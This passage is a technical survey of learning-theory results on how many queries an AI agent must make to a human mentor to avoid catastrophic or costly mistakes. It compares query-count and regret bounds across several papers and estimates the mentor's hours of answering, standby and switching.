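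The exponent is lower than in *Avoiding Catastrophe* because the new proof uses the fact that the class contains the mentor's own policy, which never disagrees with the mentor. This reduces the bound on mistakes from order 1/p² to order 1/p, so the agent can learn as much from fewer random queries. The table compares the two bounds.

| Dimension n | *Avoiding Catastrophe*: rate at T = 10^6 | *Avoiding Catastrophe*: T for a 1% rate | *Safe Learning*: rate at T = 10^6 | *Safe Learning*: T for a 1% rate |
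|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10^12 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 25% | 10^20 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 53% | 10^44 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 72% | 10^84 | 53% | 10^44 |

Plaut and colleagues call the new bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They attribute this mainly to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and suggest that data collected before the agent starts could replace many of those queries. They note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for agents that can recover from every error, so irreversible errors do not seem to be the reason for the near-linear growth.

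The query exponent also depends on how the designers set p and r. Under the general form of the theorem, they can bring it as close as they like to n/(n+1) if they accept a total risk that vanishes more slowly. For n = 1, the query count would then be close to √T. For n = 10, the query rate would still not fall to 1% before about T = 10^22.

The agent again makes random queries with a constant probability during a run, T^(−1/(2n+2)), and Plaut and colleagues again suggest doubling so that the agent need not know T. Doubling weakens this guarantee more, because the total chance of departing from the mentor's course settles at a constant, and the proof multiplies that constant by T, so the regret bound is no longer sublinear. For n = 1 and a first stage of 10^8 steps, the constant is about 6%, and the bound on average regret stays near 6% however long the agent runs. If the purchasing agent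 signs the bad ten-year contract during its first stage, restarting its learning algorithm does not cancel the contract.

### Totals for harm, averages for help

Plaut and colleagues require the total risk of catastrophe to vanish. They reject the usual goal of learning theory here, an average regret that tends to zero, because it allows any number of catastrophes provided they become rare enough. For queries, however, they require only that the average vanish, and they accept a total that grows without limit.

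A numerical comparison supports treating risk and queries differently. Suppose an agent takes a trillion steps at one per second. An average extra risk of one in a million per step makes a catastrophe practically certain. An average of one query per million steps means the mentor hears from the agent about every 12 days. A catastrophe cannot be undone, whereas a mentor who answers a question today can answer another 12 days later, and a successor can take over when the mentor retires. Plaut and colleagues also have in mind settings where people already work alongside the machine, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons. No agent could reduce its total number of queries to zero, because it starts with no knowledge and has to ask something.

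*Safe Learning* does average regret over time, but this is stricter than it looks because its definition of regret includes the later losses an early error causes. If ruin on the first step loses the full unit of reward on every later step, an average regret of 1% allows at most a 1% chance of such ruin, so that chance must tend to zero as average regret does.

A mentor's time renews, but at a fixed pace, so an average query rate is acceptable only if it fits into the mentor's day. For n = 1 and T = 10^12, the average is one question every 100 seconds, day and night, and questions would come far more often in the early years. A vanishing rate guarantees a lower average over some longer horizon, but that does not help the mentor of an agent already built. Some help does not renew, for example when the agent's owner has bought a fixed number of consultations. Plaut and colleagues treat queries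 and regret as separate objectives and say it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

Their model also assumes that asking is harmless. The mentor answers at once, and the only risk on that step comes from the mentor's own action. But a surgical robot that stops to ask may leave a patient waiting with an open wound. If each pause had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, ten billion queries would cause about 10,000 deaths, even if the robot asked on only 1% of steps. Queries would then cause irreversible harm, and by the standard Plaut and colleagues apply to such harm, a vanishing query rate would not be enough.

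## Proofs that cap the total or the queries per episode

Plaut and colleagues' agents keep making random queries for as long as they run. An agent can permanently stop querying if it has a finite list of candidate rules for the mentor's behaviour and the mentor always follows one of them.

### Asking only when the candidates disagree

Suppose the purchasing agent has 500 candidate rulebooks, each of which names exactly one action for every situation, and the manager always follows one of them. If all the remaining rulebooks name the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent asks the manager and deletes every rulebook that named a different action. Each query deletes at least one rulebook, because the agent asks only when the remaining rulebooks disagree. The agent therefore asks at most 499 times, since after 499 deletions only the manager's rulebook would remain. It also makes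 no mistakes, because it acts alone only when the manager's rulebook agrees with all the others that remain. For N candidates, the cap is N − 1 queries at any horizon.

Li, Littman and Walsh call this the enumeration algorithm in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). In their KWIK framework, a learner either predicts the answer for each input or replies "I don't know" and then observes the answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a limit that does not depend on how many inputs arrive, even if an opponent chooses them. Each such reply is a query, so a KWIK proof bounds the total number of queries.

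Li and colleagues use the example of a bar to show the value of a short list. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups, and an owner who learned about each group separately might need an answer for every one. But there are only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 379 answers.

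The cap does not limit how late a query can come. If only a rare kind of contract distinguishes the last two rulebooks, the purchasing agent may ask its final question after a billion steps.

The cap also holds if the manager follows none of the rulebooks. But the remaining rulebooks may then all agree on an action the manager would never choose, and the agent will take it without asking every time the situation arises. Li and colleagues leave the case of a wrong list as an open problem.

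Some lists of N candidates require N − 1 queries. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an example that applies to a manager who rejects exactly one of 1,024 suppliers. Any new supplier could be the rejected one, so the agent may have to ask about 1,023 of them. Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner allowed one mistake needs at most about √(2N) "I don't know" replies for any list of N candidates, or about 45 here. However, their learner sees the right answer after every prediction, whereas a purchasing agent that signs with the rejected supplier without asking may never find out that it was wrong.

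An infinite list can also have a cap on total queries. Suppose the manager scores each offer by a fixed weighted sum of price, delivery time and warranty length, and reveals the exact score when asked. The scores of three sufficiently different offers determine the three weights, so the agent never needs more than three queries. The bound is much larger when the scores are noisy. For d weights, Li and colleagues report a bound of order d³/ε⁴, which is about 270,000 for d = 3 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

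For other infinite lists, the number of queries has no cap even without noise. Suppose the manager accepts any offer below a secret price. The agent then has to ask only about prices between the highest it knows to be acceptable and the lowest it knows to be too high. If prices are drawn uniformly at random from a range, this gap is roughly proportional to 1/t after t steps. Over T steps, the agent makes no mistakes and about 2 ln T queries, or 28 in a million steps and 55 in a trillion. An opponent who always named a price inside the gap could make the agent ask on every step.

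### Why a random mentor adds a logarithm

Elimination fails if the mentor's choices are partly random, because one answer no longer rules out a candidate. Suppose a mentor takes the left of two routes with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent wants to take the route that the mentor prefers. The agent asks n times and settles on the more frequent answer. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of random observations strays far from its expected value. Here the average has to stray by 0.1 to mislead the agent, so the chance of settling on the wrong route is at most

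exp(−2 × n × 0.1²) = exp(−0.02n).

If the agent settles on the wrong route and stops asking, it is wrong on every remaining step, and nearly T steps may remain. To keep the expected number of wrong steps below 1, the chance of settling on the wrong route has to be below 1/T. This takes about 50 ln T queries, which is 691 for a million steps and 1,382 for a trillion. An agent that doesn't know T can keep its query count at 50 ln t at every step t. It then asks again each time t has grown by about 2%, so it never stops asking permanently, but after the millionth step it waits about 20,000 steps before its next query.

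The designers could instead accept a fixed chance of error, say one in a million, over the agent's whole life. The agent then asks 691 times in total, whatever the horizon, and stops. In at most one run in a million, it settles on the wrong route and no later query corrects it. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore reach one after a million steps and a million after a trillion.

A more efficient test reduces the number of queries but does not remove this choice. If the agent stops as soon as the odds reach a million to one, it needs about 170 answers on average. But for any sequence of F answers, a mentor who prefers right is at least (2/3)^F times as likely to give it as a mentor who prefers left. Every finite cap therefore leaves some chance of a permanent error.

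Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for a related task, where the learner must estimate the probability itself to within ε. Their limit is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), or 725 queries for ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million. It is slightly larger because their learner must guard against errors in both directions.

### A total that grows with how far the agent looks ahead

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a limit on the number of queries an agent makes over an infinite life in an environment with traps. The agent values a reward n steps ahead γⁿ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. It looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9999 corresponds to 10,000 steps.

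The agent has N hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis in proportion to the current probabilities and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and if not, it asks the mentor to act. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so an action that passes this check is safe as long as the true hypothesis has not been dropped.

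The mentor must also have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state, but it can still perform poorly overall. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent has to outperform a mediocre mentor.

The theorem limits the probability that the agent makes more than K queries in its whole life. If we leave out the factors that do not depend on γ or K, the limit is

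(1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) × (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

To keep the part with K at a given level, K has to grow like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so an agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead needs a cap ten times as large. The part without K is a failure probability, which a larger cap does not reduce. It covers runs in which the agent drops the true hypothesis, and the theorem does not limit the number of queries in those runs. A lower threshold for dropping hypotheses would make this happen less often, but false hypotheses would stay longer and cause more queries.

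The omitted factors can make the bound too weak to be useful. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, the mentor takes the best action at least 10% of the time, and recoverable errors carry no penalty. Kosoy's proof leaves one constant unspecified, and we set it to 1. For an agent that looks a trillion steps ahead, the formula gives a failure probability of about 8%, and capping queries at 56 million adds another percentage point. If the agent looks ahead less than about 46 million steps, the formula gives a failure probability above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

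Apart from these failures, the total is finite for each γ, but it is larger for agents built to look further ahead. Kosoy notes that the algorithm is not anytime, because its parameters depend on γ.

### When the mentor has clear preferences

The number of queries also depends on how strongly the mentor prefers one action. If the mentor in the route example went left with probability 0.49 or 0.51, the agent would need about 69,000 queries instead of 691 for the same reliability. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove query bounds that depend on the strength of this preference in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, for agents that meet a new situation on each step. They define the margin in a situation as the probability of the mentor's most likely action minus that of the next most likely. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2.

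Their agent estimates the mentor's probabilities and keeps track of the alternative estimates that still fit the answers reasonably well. It asks if the estimated margin is so small that one of these alternatives could favour a different action. With high probability, the number of queries is at most of order

T(m) + D × R/m²

for every margin level m, where T(m) is the number of steps on which the true margin is at most m. R measures the error of the method that estimates the probabilities. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of situations can keep surprising an agent that has learned from the earlier ones.

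If every margin is above some level m, T(m) is zero. For a finite list of N candidates, R is of order ln N and D is at most N − 1, so the total is of order (N ln N)/m². This bound barely depends on the horizon T, but the agent's rule for when to ask still contains ln(4 (ln T)²/δ). With δ at one in a million, this term rises from about 20.5 at a million steps to 21.8 at a trillion. The result is therefore very close to a bounded-total guarantee, except that the agent still needs to know T.

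The cap no longer holds if margins can be arbitrarily small. If the manager is equally likely to accept or reject some kind of offer, no number of answers will reveal a preference, so the agent may ask every time such an offer arrives. The agent gains little from these queries, because accepting and rejecting match the manager's answer equally often.

Sekhari and colleagues also treat a case in between, in which situations arrive at random and the share with a margin below m is at most proportional to m^ρ. A larger ρ means that close calls are rarer. T(m) is then of order m^ρ × T, which grows with m, while the other part of the bound shrinks like 1/m². The two are equal at m = T^(−1/(ρ+2)), which gives a query count of order

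T^(2/(ρ+2)),

apart from logarithms and the factors D and R. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1 and the count is of order T^(2/3). For ρ = 2 it is √T. The query rate vanishes in both cases, but the total has no cap.

The same work extends the method to tasks of several steps, in which the agent's actions determine what it meets next. The margin matters only in situations that the mentor's preferred actions would lead to. For example, a human driver may be sure what to do on an ordinary road but unsure in an emergency that only a learner would cause, and that uncertainty does not raise the bound. If the margin exceeds some level in every situation the mentor's preferred actions would lead to, the bound on total queries depends on the number of episodes only through logarithms.

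### Counting queries during training

Several results from 2026 count the queries an agent needs before its training can end. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) let designers choose a tolerated shortfall ε, the most by which the trained agent's expected reward per episode may fall below the expert's. Their algorithm, OVI, learns a policy one step of the episode at a time, starting with the first. For each step, it runs the policy learned so far, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and uses the answers to extend the policy.

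For a tolerated shortfall of ε, OVI needs at most about 1/ε⁴ queries, multiplied by factors for the length of the task and the complexity of the learner. A variant, OVI+, reduces this to about 1/ε². Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 16 for OVI and by 4 for OVI+.

For simple yes-or-no rules without noise, high accuracy can require far fewer queries. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies rules that separate the two answers by a flat boundary. The learner picks examples from a pool and asks for their labels. If the pool covers all directions well enough, the number of labels grows only as ln(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error rate. But the learner may have to search an enormous pool to find useful examples, and a working agent can't choose which situations it meets.

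More queries do not always improve accuracy. In *Ask to Learn*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that starts with old records and can query a simulator. In a medical version, the agent picks a patient's condition and a stage of treatment, a model of physicians' decisions picks the treatment, and the simulator returns the result. If the physician model never picks a certain treatment for some condition, queries cannot show that treatment's effect there, and the agent must rely on the old records. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting limit on accuracy a certification limit. Their algorithm stops after finitely many queries, either when it reaches the target accuracy or when it finds that further queries cannot help enough. In their experiments, it reached the target with 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread queries evenly or sent them where data were scarce.

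Designers can also stop training after a fixed number of queries, regardless of accuracy. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a rule that ends training once the number of queries reaches a budget B or the number of steps reaches a separate limit.

These counts exclude queries after deployment. A trained policy that cannot ask makes none. But if the company gives its purchasing agent a button for calling the manager, a training bound of 10,000 queries does not limit how often the agent presses it. The accuracy guarantee also applies only to the kind of task in the training data, which may not include next year's suppliers.

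A small shortfall adds up during deployment. At 1% of a purchase's value, 10,000 purchases can lose as much as 100 whole purchases. To limit the total loss, designers have to train longer for a longer deployment. Suppose that n training episodes, with one query each, reduce the shortfall to 1/√n, and that each training episode counts as a complete loss. Over M further episodes, the total loss is at most

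n + M/√n,

which is smallest when n is about (M/2)^(2/3). For a million purchases, the best n is about 6,300. The training count is fixed once M is fixed, but across agents built for longer and longer deployments it grows like M^(2/3).

### Caps for each episode

A cap on queries per episode protects the mentor even before the agent has learned anything. If the purchasing agent can ask at most twice per purchase, the manager knows in advance to expect no more than two interruptions from each purchase. A counter enforces the cap, so it does not depend on assumptions about the manager's behaviour or the agent's list of hypotheses.

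An agent that is unsure and has no queries left may make a mistake if it acts anyway. If it can abandon the purchase without harm, the agent with 500 rulebooks can keep both guarantees. It makes at most 499 queries in its life and uses two of them in every purchase it abandons, so it abandons at most 249 purchases and still makes no mistakes. A surgical robot usually cannot abandon its task without harm.

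A constant cap on queries per episode still lets the total grow in proportion to the number of episodes, K, because each episode brings a new allowance. The total grows more slowly only if the cap falls. Because queries come in whole numbers, a cap that never rises either stays at 1 or more forever or reaches zero, which bounds the total. For example, if the agent may ask twice in each of the first 100 purchases, once in each of the next 900 and never again, it makes at most 1,100 queries.

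Any growth in between requires a cap that is zero in some episodes and positive in later ones. For example, if the agent may ask once in each of purchases 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total grows like √K.

Schedules like these reduce the allowance whether or not the agent is ready. The first ten-year contract may come up in purchase 1,001, just after the allowance reaches zero. Under elimination, the agent stops querying only when the remaining rulebooks agree, but a late purchase can trigger many queries at once.

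### The same choice for mistakes

Researchers have faced the same choice between an average and a count when measuring an agent's mistakes. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) consider agents that repeat an episodic task without a mentor. The gap in an episode is the best possible expected reward minus the expected reward of the agent's policy, and regret is the sum of the gaps. If regret is sublinear, the average gap tends to zero. But an agent that acts as badly as possible in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and perfectly in all others, has regret of order √T after T episodes and never stops making serious mistakes. Dann and colleagues point out that if the agent were treating patients, an optimal regret bound would still allow infinitely many of them to receive the worst possible treatment.

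With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound instead limits the number of episodes whose gap exceeds a chosen level ε. It allows smaller gaps to continue forever, and many PAC algorithms stop learning once they are within ε of the best policy.

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger standard, Uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε must stay below a limit for every ε at once, and that limit may grow no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε. This also limits regret, the sum of the gaps. If at most C/ε² episodes have a gap above ε, for every ε, then the k-th largest gap is at most √(C/k), so regret over T episodes is at most 2√(C × T). The agent that makes serious mistakes in the perfect-square episodes shows that a regret limit does not imply Uniform-PAC. Likewise, a bounded query count implies a vanishing query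 rate, but the converse fails.

Many algorithms with low regret keep returning to bad actions because of a logarithm like the one in the route example. They measure uncertainty about an action by √(ln T/n), where n is the number of times they have tried it. While the agent avoids the action, n stays the same and ln T grows, so the agent eventually tries it again. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, replaces ln T with ln(ln n) plus a constant. The uncertainty then does not grow while the agent avoids the action, so the agent can permanently stop trying a bad action.

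UBEV achieves this only by allowing a fixed failure probability δ. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound for small ε with sublinear expected regret in every problem, even when there are only two actions with random rewards. An agent that gives up on an action after finitely many tries may, through bad luck, have given up the better one. It then loses some reward on every later step, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T. UBEV's regret bound, of order √T, avoids this conflict because it holds only with probability 1 − δ. The agent that stops after 691 queries runs the same kind of risk, while the agent that keeps its count at 50 ln t avoids it because it never stops querying its mentor for good.

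## Proofs of how many mistakes fewer queries cause

The finite caps in the previous section rely on helpful assumptions, such as a short list of rulebooks that includes the manager's, or on accepting some chance of lasting error. Lower bounds show how much regret is unavoidable with few queries when neither condition holds. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm has at least a certain amount of regret in some environment.

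### Near-certain catastrophe at a vanishing query rate

Plaut and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret in *Avoiding Catastrophe*. Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus the agent's, so it is at most 1. If the mentor may follow any policy that satisfies local generalization, the worst-case expected regret of every algorithm with a sublinear query count tends to 1 as T grows. So for large T, there is an environment where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The bound holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

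The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. Plaut and colleagues divide the range into f equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is safe throughout it. The other action is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises linearly to L/(2f) at the middle, the most that local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the tosses can be independent, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. In the manager example, decisions on offers between €40 and €41 would give no clue about offers between €41 and €42.

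With k queries, the agent can learn the safe action in at most k sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and half its guesses are wrong on average. A wrong guess adds an average risk of L/(4f), so the total extra risk over T steps is about

T × (1 − k/f) × 1/2 × L/(4f).

If there are few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are very many, each mistake adds little risk. With as many sections as steps and L = 1, even an agent that is wrong on every step has a better than 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The total is largest at f = 2k, where it equals LT/(32k). (The published proof uses about √(kT) sections, which also covers agents with very few queries.)

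This total depends only on the query rate, k/T. For L = 1, an agent that asks on 10% of steps has about a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe. At a rate of 1% the chance is below 5%, and at 0.1% it is less than one in a trillion. A longer run at the same rate barely changes these figures, but as the rate falls towards zero, so does the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The worst case has more sections at longer horizons. If there were always 500, the agent could ask once in each and never make a mistake. The set of possible mentor policies would then have a VC dimension of 500, but the worst case needs a VC dimension that grows without limit. This is why the agents with vanishing query rates described earlier need a learnable policy class. They also need local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a vanishing query rate cannot always avoid mistakes, even if the VC dimension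 is finite and the inputs are partly random, and without local generalization a single mistake could be fatal.

### Regret with a budget of k queries

When the agent can recover from its mistakes, a small query budget adds some regret but does not ruin the agent. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) calculate how much regret it adds in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*. Their agent chooses among a fixed set of actions on each of T steps, and an opponent has assigned every action a loss between 0 and 1 for every step. On up to k steps, the agent can ask which action has the lowest loss on that step. Their example is a platform that decides whether to flag each new post as harmful and can send only k posts to human reviewers.

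Regret is the agent's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. For the platform, the fixed actions are "always flag" and "never flag". The best fixed action is a much weaker standard than a mentor, because a reviewer who judged every post correctly would do at least as well as either action. The lower bounds therefore also hold for regret against such a reviewer, but an agent that matches the best fixed action may do far worse than the reviewer.

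Russo and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that agree apart from constants and logarithms. If the agent sees the losses of all actions after every step (full feedback), the best achievable regret is of order

min(√T, T/k).

If it sees losses only on the steps where it asks, the order is

min(T/√k, T²/k²).

A purchasing agent has the second kind of feedback if it learns whether a decision was right only by asking the manager. The table gives both values for a million steps, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

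| Queries k | Query rate | Regret with full feedback | Regret with feedback only from queries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10 | 100 |

With full feedback, 100 queries do not reduce the agent's regret, which would be about 1,000 without any. When feedback comes only from queries, raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 cuts regret tenfold, and raising it another tenfold cuts regret a hundredfold.

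Both lower bounds come from an example with two actions whose losses are equal on most steps. On a share s of the steps, exactly one action is right. One action is right slightly more often than the other, so choosing the worse one adds an average of ε to the loss per step. Ignoring constants, the agent must observe about s/ε² steps to tell which action is better. If it observes N steps in total, an opponent can keep it in doubt by setting s = ε² × N. The agent's wrong choices then add about ε × T to its loss. Each query reduces the loss by about s, because it reveals the right action even when the best fixed action is wrong, so k queries reduce it by about k × ε² × N.

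The loss and the recovery are equal at ε = T/(kN). Somewhat below that value, the agent still has regret of order T²/(kN), which is T/k with full feedback (N = T) and T²/k² with feedback only from queries (N = k). For small k, this ε would require a share s above 1, so the opponent can only use an ε of about 1/√N. That gives the other two terms, √T with full feedback and T/√k with feedback only from queries.

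In many tasks the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that queries may help little in such tasks. If the rewards of different actions can be correlated, regret over T steps with k queries is at least of order √(T − k), so 500,000 queries in a million steps reduce this bound only from about 1,000 to 707. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides which of two actions is better on each step. The two possible environments differ only in the rewards of the action that loses the toss, which a query never reveals. If rewards are independent across actions and steps, the best achievable regret is of order min(T/k, √(T − k)), and queries help about as much as they do with full feedback.

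### A fixed cap leaves a fixed share of mistakes

Suppose the agent gets feedback only from queries and can make at most k = 100 of them in its lifetime. Once the number of steps T exceeds 1,000, the smaller term is T/√k, or T/10. Worst-case regret is then about 100,000 after a million steps. It stays near a tenth of all steps however long the agent runs, so an agent with a fixed cap cannot guarantee vanishing average regret in this model.

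The omitted constants can change that share but not make it shrink as T grows. Suppose exactly one of two actions is right on each step, one action is right 54% of the time and the other 46%, and the agent does not know which is which. After 100 answers, even the best possible method leaves about a 21% chance of preferring the worse action. That choice adds mistakes equal to 8% of the remaining steps, so the expected regret is about 1.7% of all steps at any horizon. Raising the cap to 10,000 makes these two actions easy to tell apart, but an opponent can bring the frequencies closer, to 50.4% and 49.6%. The expected regret is then about 0.17% of all steps, again at any horizon.

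This conflict does not arise with full feedback, because the agent learns without asking and its average regret vanishes even with no queries. The conflict also disappears if the cap can grow with T, however slowly.

A similar limit applies to some learners that consult a program instead of a person. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) studies learners that call a program to find the rule that best fits given data. Even for some very simple classes of rules, a learner limited to 100 calls has a worst-case regret of about 0.5% of all steps on long runs.

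### Why finite caps are still possible

The cap of 499 queries for the agent that eliminates rulebooks is consistent with the lower bounds because one of its rulebooks is always right. In the 54% example, both actions are often wrong, so no single answer can rule out either one.

A bound in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) shows how much this assumption matters. The algorithm learns which of several experts should handle each case, and uses queries to find out how costly an expert's answer would be. The bound on its expected number of queries at each step is proportional to E*, the error of the best rule in the class, plus a term that shrinks over time. The bound on the total grows only logarithmically with T if E* is zero, but includes a term proportional to 1% of T if E* is 1%.

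A known margin also helps because an opponent cannot bring the mentor's two frequencies closer after seeing the cap, which is 691 queries in the route example. Average regret still does not vanish under that cap but settles at one in a million or less, which may be low enough for the designers.

### The logarithm in online deferral

The agent in the route example needs about 50 ln T queries to keep its expected number of wrong steps below 1. A recent lower bound shows that no method can avoid such a logarithm in a similar problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that gives each answer with a confidence level. The system either returns the answer or defers the case to human experts, who are always right but have limited time. It learns whether an answer was correct only if it defers, and only after an expert reaches the case in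 the queue.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and experts respond at once. The best policy then defers at confidence levels where the model is right less than 75% of the time and returns the answers at all other levels. The system has to learn which levels are which. Saketos and colleagues consider all algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the model's true accuracies. At each level where the best policy would return the answers, such an algorithm must still send experts an average of at least about

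ln T / kl(h, τ)

cases when T is large. Here h is the true accuracy at that level, τ is the threshold of 75%, and kl is the relative entropy, which measures how much evidence one review provides, on average, that the accuracy is h and not τ.

For an accuracy of 90%, kl is about 0.072, so the system needs about 190 reviews in a million steps and 380 in a trillion. For 80%, it needs about 2,000 and 4,000, because 80% is harder to tell from 75%. A system given the accuracies in advance would need none of these reviews.

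As in the route example, a system that stopped asking sooner would be too likely to make a lasting error, because it gets no feedback on the answers it returns. In simulations by Saketos and colleagues, a version that relied on its average accuracy at each level had this problem. Their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, so it asks more while it has little evidence.

### Stating the count together with the error

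A low query count is an advantage only at a stated level of error. Again ignoring constants, an agent that gets feedback only from queries can keep average regret at 1% with 10,000 queries over any horizon of a million steps or more. To keep total regret at 100, it must query on a tenth of all steps, which is 100 billion queries in a trillion steps. Whether the same kind of agent can have a lifetime cap on queries or must keep asking forever therefore depends on whether its designers set a target for average or total regret.

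The best budget also depends on how much a query counts relative to a mistake, where a mistake means one unit of regret. If they count equally, the budget of 10,000 is the best of the three in the table, with a combined total of 20,000 queries and mistakes, against 100,100 for either of the others. The budget of 100,000 is best if a mistake counts 100 times as much as a query, and the budget of 100 is best if the reverse is true.

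Some papers include a penalty for each query in the regret. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3) when the available experts change over time, or √T under an extra condition. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of order √T × log T for a system that sees the true outcome after every step. Neither bound caps the number of queries, because the comparator also asks whenever the advice is worth the penalty. If asking is worthwhile on 10% of steps, an agent with low regret may keep asking at that rate for as long as it runs.

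## Calculating the overseer's hours from a query bound

A fixed penalty per query covers the time a mentor spends answering and little else. The mentor may also have to stay within reach between queries and needs time to get back to other work after each one. In a busy hour, one mentor may not be enough. The cost in hours therefore has four parts:

cost = answering + standby + switching + peak load.

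- Answering is the number of queries times the time per answer. A bounded total limits it, and so does a growth bound with known constants. A vanishing rate limits only the answering time per unit of the agent's work.
- Standby is the time the mentor spends waiting until released, times the share of each waiting hour that is useless for other work. Only a known stopping point ends it.
- Switching is the number of separate interruptions times the time the mentor needs to resume other work. Interruptions cannot outnumber queries, so a limit on the count limits switching too.
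- Peak load is the cost of keeping extra people ready for the busiest hour. A per-episode cap limits it if the number of episodes in an hour is also limited. A bounded total does so only weakly, because all the queries could come in the same hour.

### One agent over one year

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps a second and queries its mentor at every step whose number is a perfect square, which gives about √T queries in T steps. The mentor takes a minute to answer each query, and the agent keeps working while it waits. The table compares this agent with one that makes ln T queries on average.

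| | First hour | First day | Last day of the year | Whole year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| √T: queries | 1,900 | 9,300 | 240 | 178,000 |
| √T: hours of answers | 32 | 155 | 4 | 2,960 |
| ln T: queries | 15 | 18 | 0.003 | 24 |

If total queries grew as √T, 32 mentors would have to work at once to keep up in the first hour. A single mentor working 24 hours a day would fall further behind for ten days, until 15,000 queries were waiting, and would catch up only after six weeks.

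If the agent instead stopped work until each answer came, it would never have more than one open query, but it would complete about 2 million steps on the first day instead of 86 million. Over the year, it would spend about 2,500 hours waiting, more than a quarter of the time.

By the last day, a query comes about every six minutes. Suppose the mentor needs five minutes to get back to other work after each one (the next section reports measured effects of interruptions). If each answer takes one minute, the mentor has almost no time for that work before the next query, so four hours of answering takes up the whole 24-hour day. If the agent could send its queries in hourly batches, there would be 24 interruptions instead of 240, and answering and switching would take about six hours in total.

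If the agent makes ln T queries, answering them takes 24 minutes over the whole year. But if the agent needs each answer promptly, someone must be on call for all 8,760 hours and will spend almost all of that time waiting. On average, the agent makes fewer than one query in the second half of the year, and fewer than one in the whole of the next year.

### Paying people to wait

Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, give a formula for the cost of standby. They study online workers who receive a small wage for staying on call while they do other tasks. When a worker leaves the pool to do a job, the system recruits a replacement. The cost per minute is

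wage × (pool size − average number of unfilled places).

Suppose jobs arrive half as fast as the system can recruit a replacement. A pool of three keeps the chance that nobody is available below 5%. At half a cent per worker per minute, this pool costs about $18 a day. If no jobs came, it would cost $21.60, because all three places would always be full. For a pool of fixed size, fewer queries therefore mean a slightly higher standby bill.

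*"Is there anything else I can help you with?"*, a 2017 paper, describes a chatbot whose replies came from online workers. It gives a cost of $115.20 a day for keeping ten workers ready to respond within 20 seconds. That would cost about $42,000 a year, or $1,750 for each of the 24 queries under a ln T bound. The chatbot's developers instead recruited most workers when a conversation began, and spent an average of $28.90 a day.

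An agent that can use late answers doesn't need anyone on standby. The essay *human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a system that consults a person with a small probability, such as 0.001%, each time it needs feedback. Otherwise it acts on a prediction of what the person would have said. The real feedback can arrive long after the decision. But at 1,000 decisions a second, a probability of 0.001% means 864 consultations a day. At a minute each, these take over 14 hours a day for as long as the system runs.

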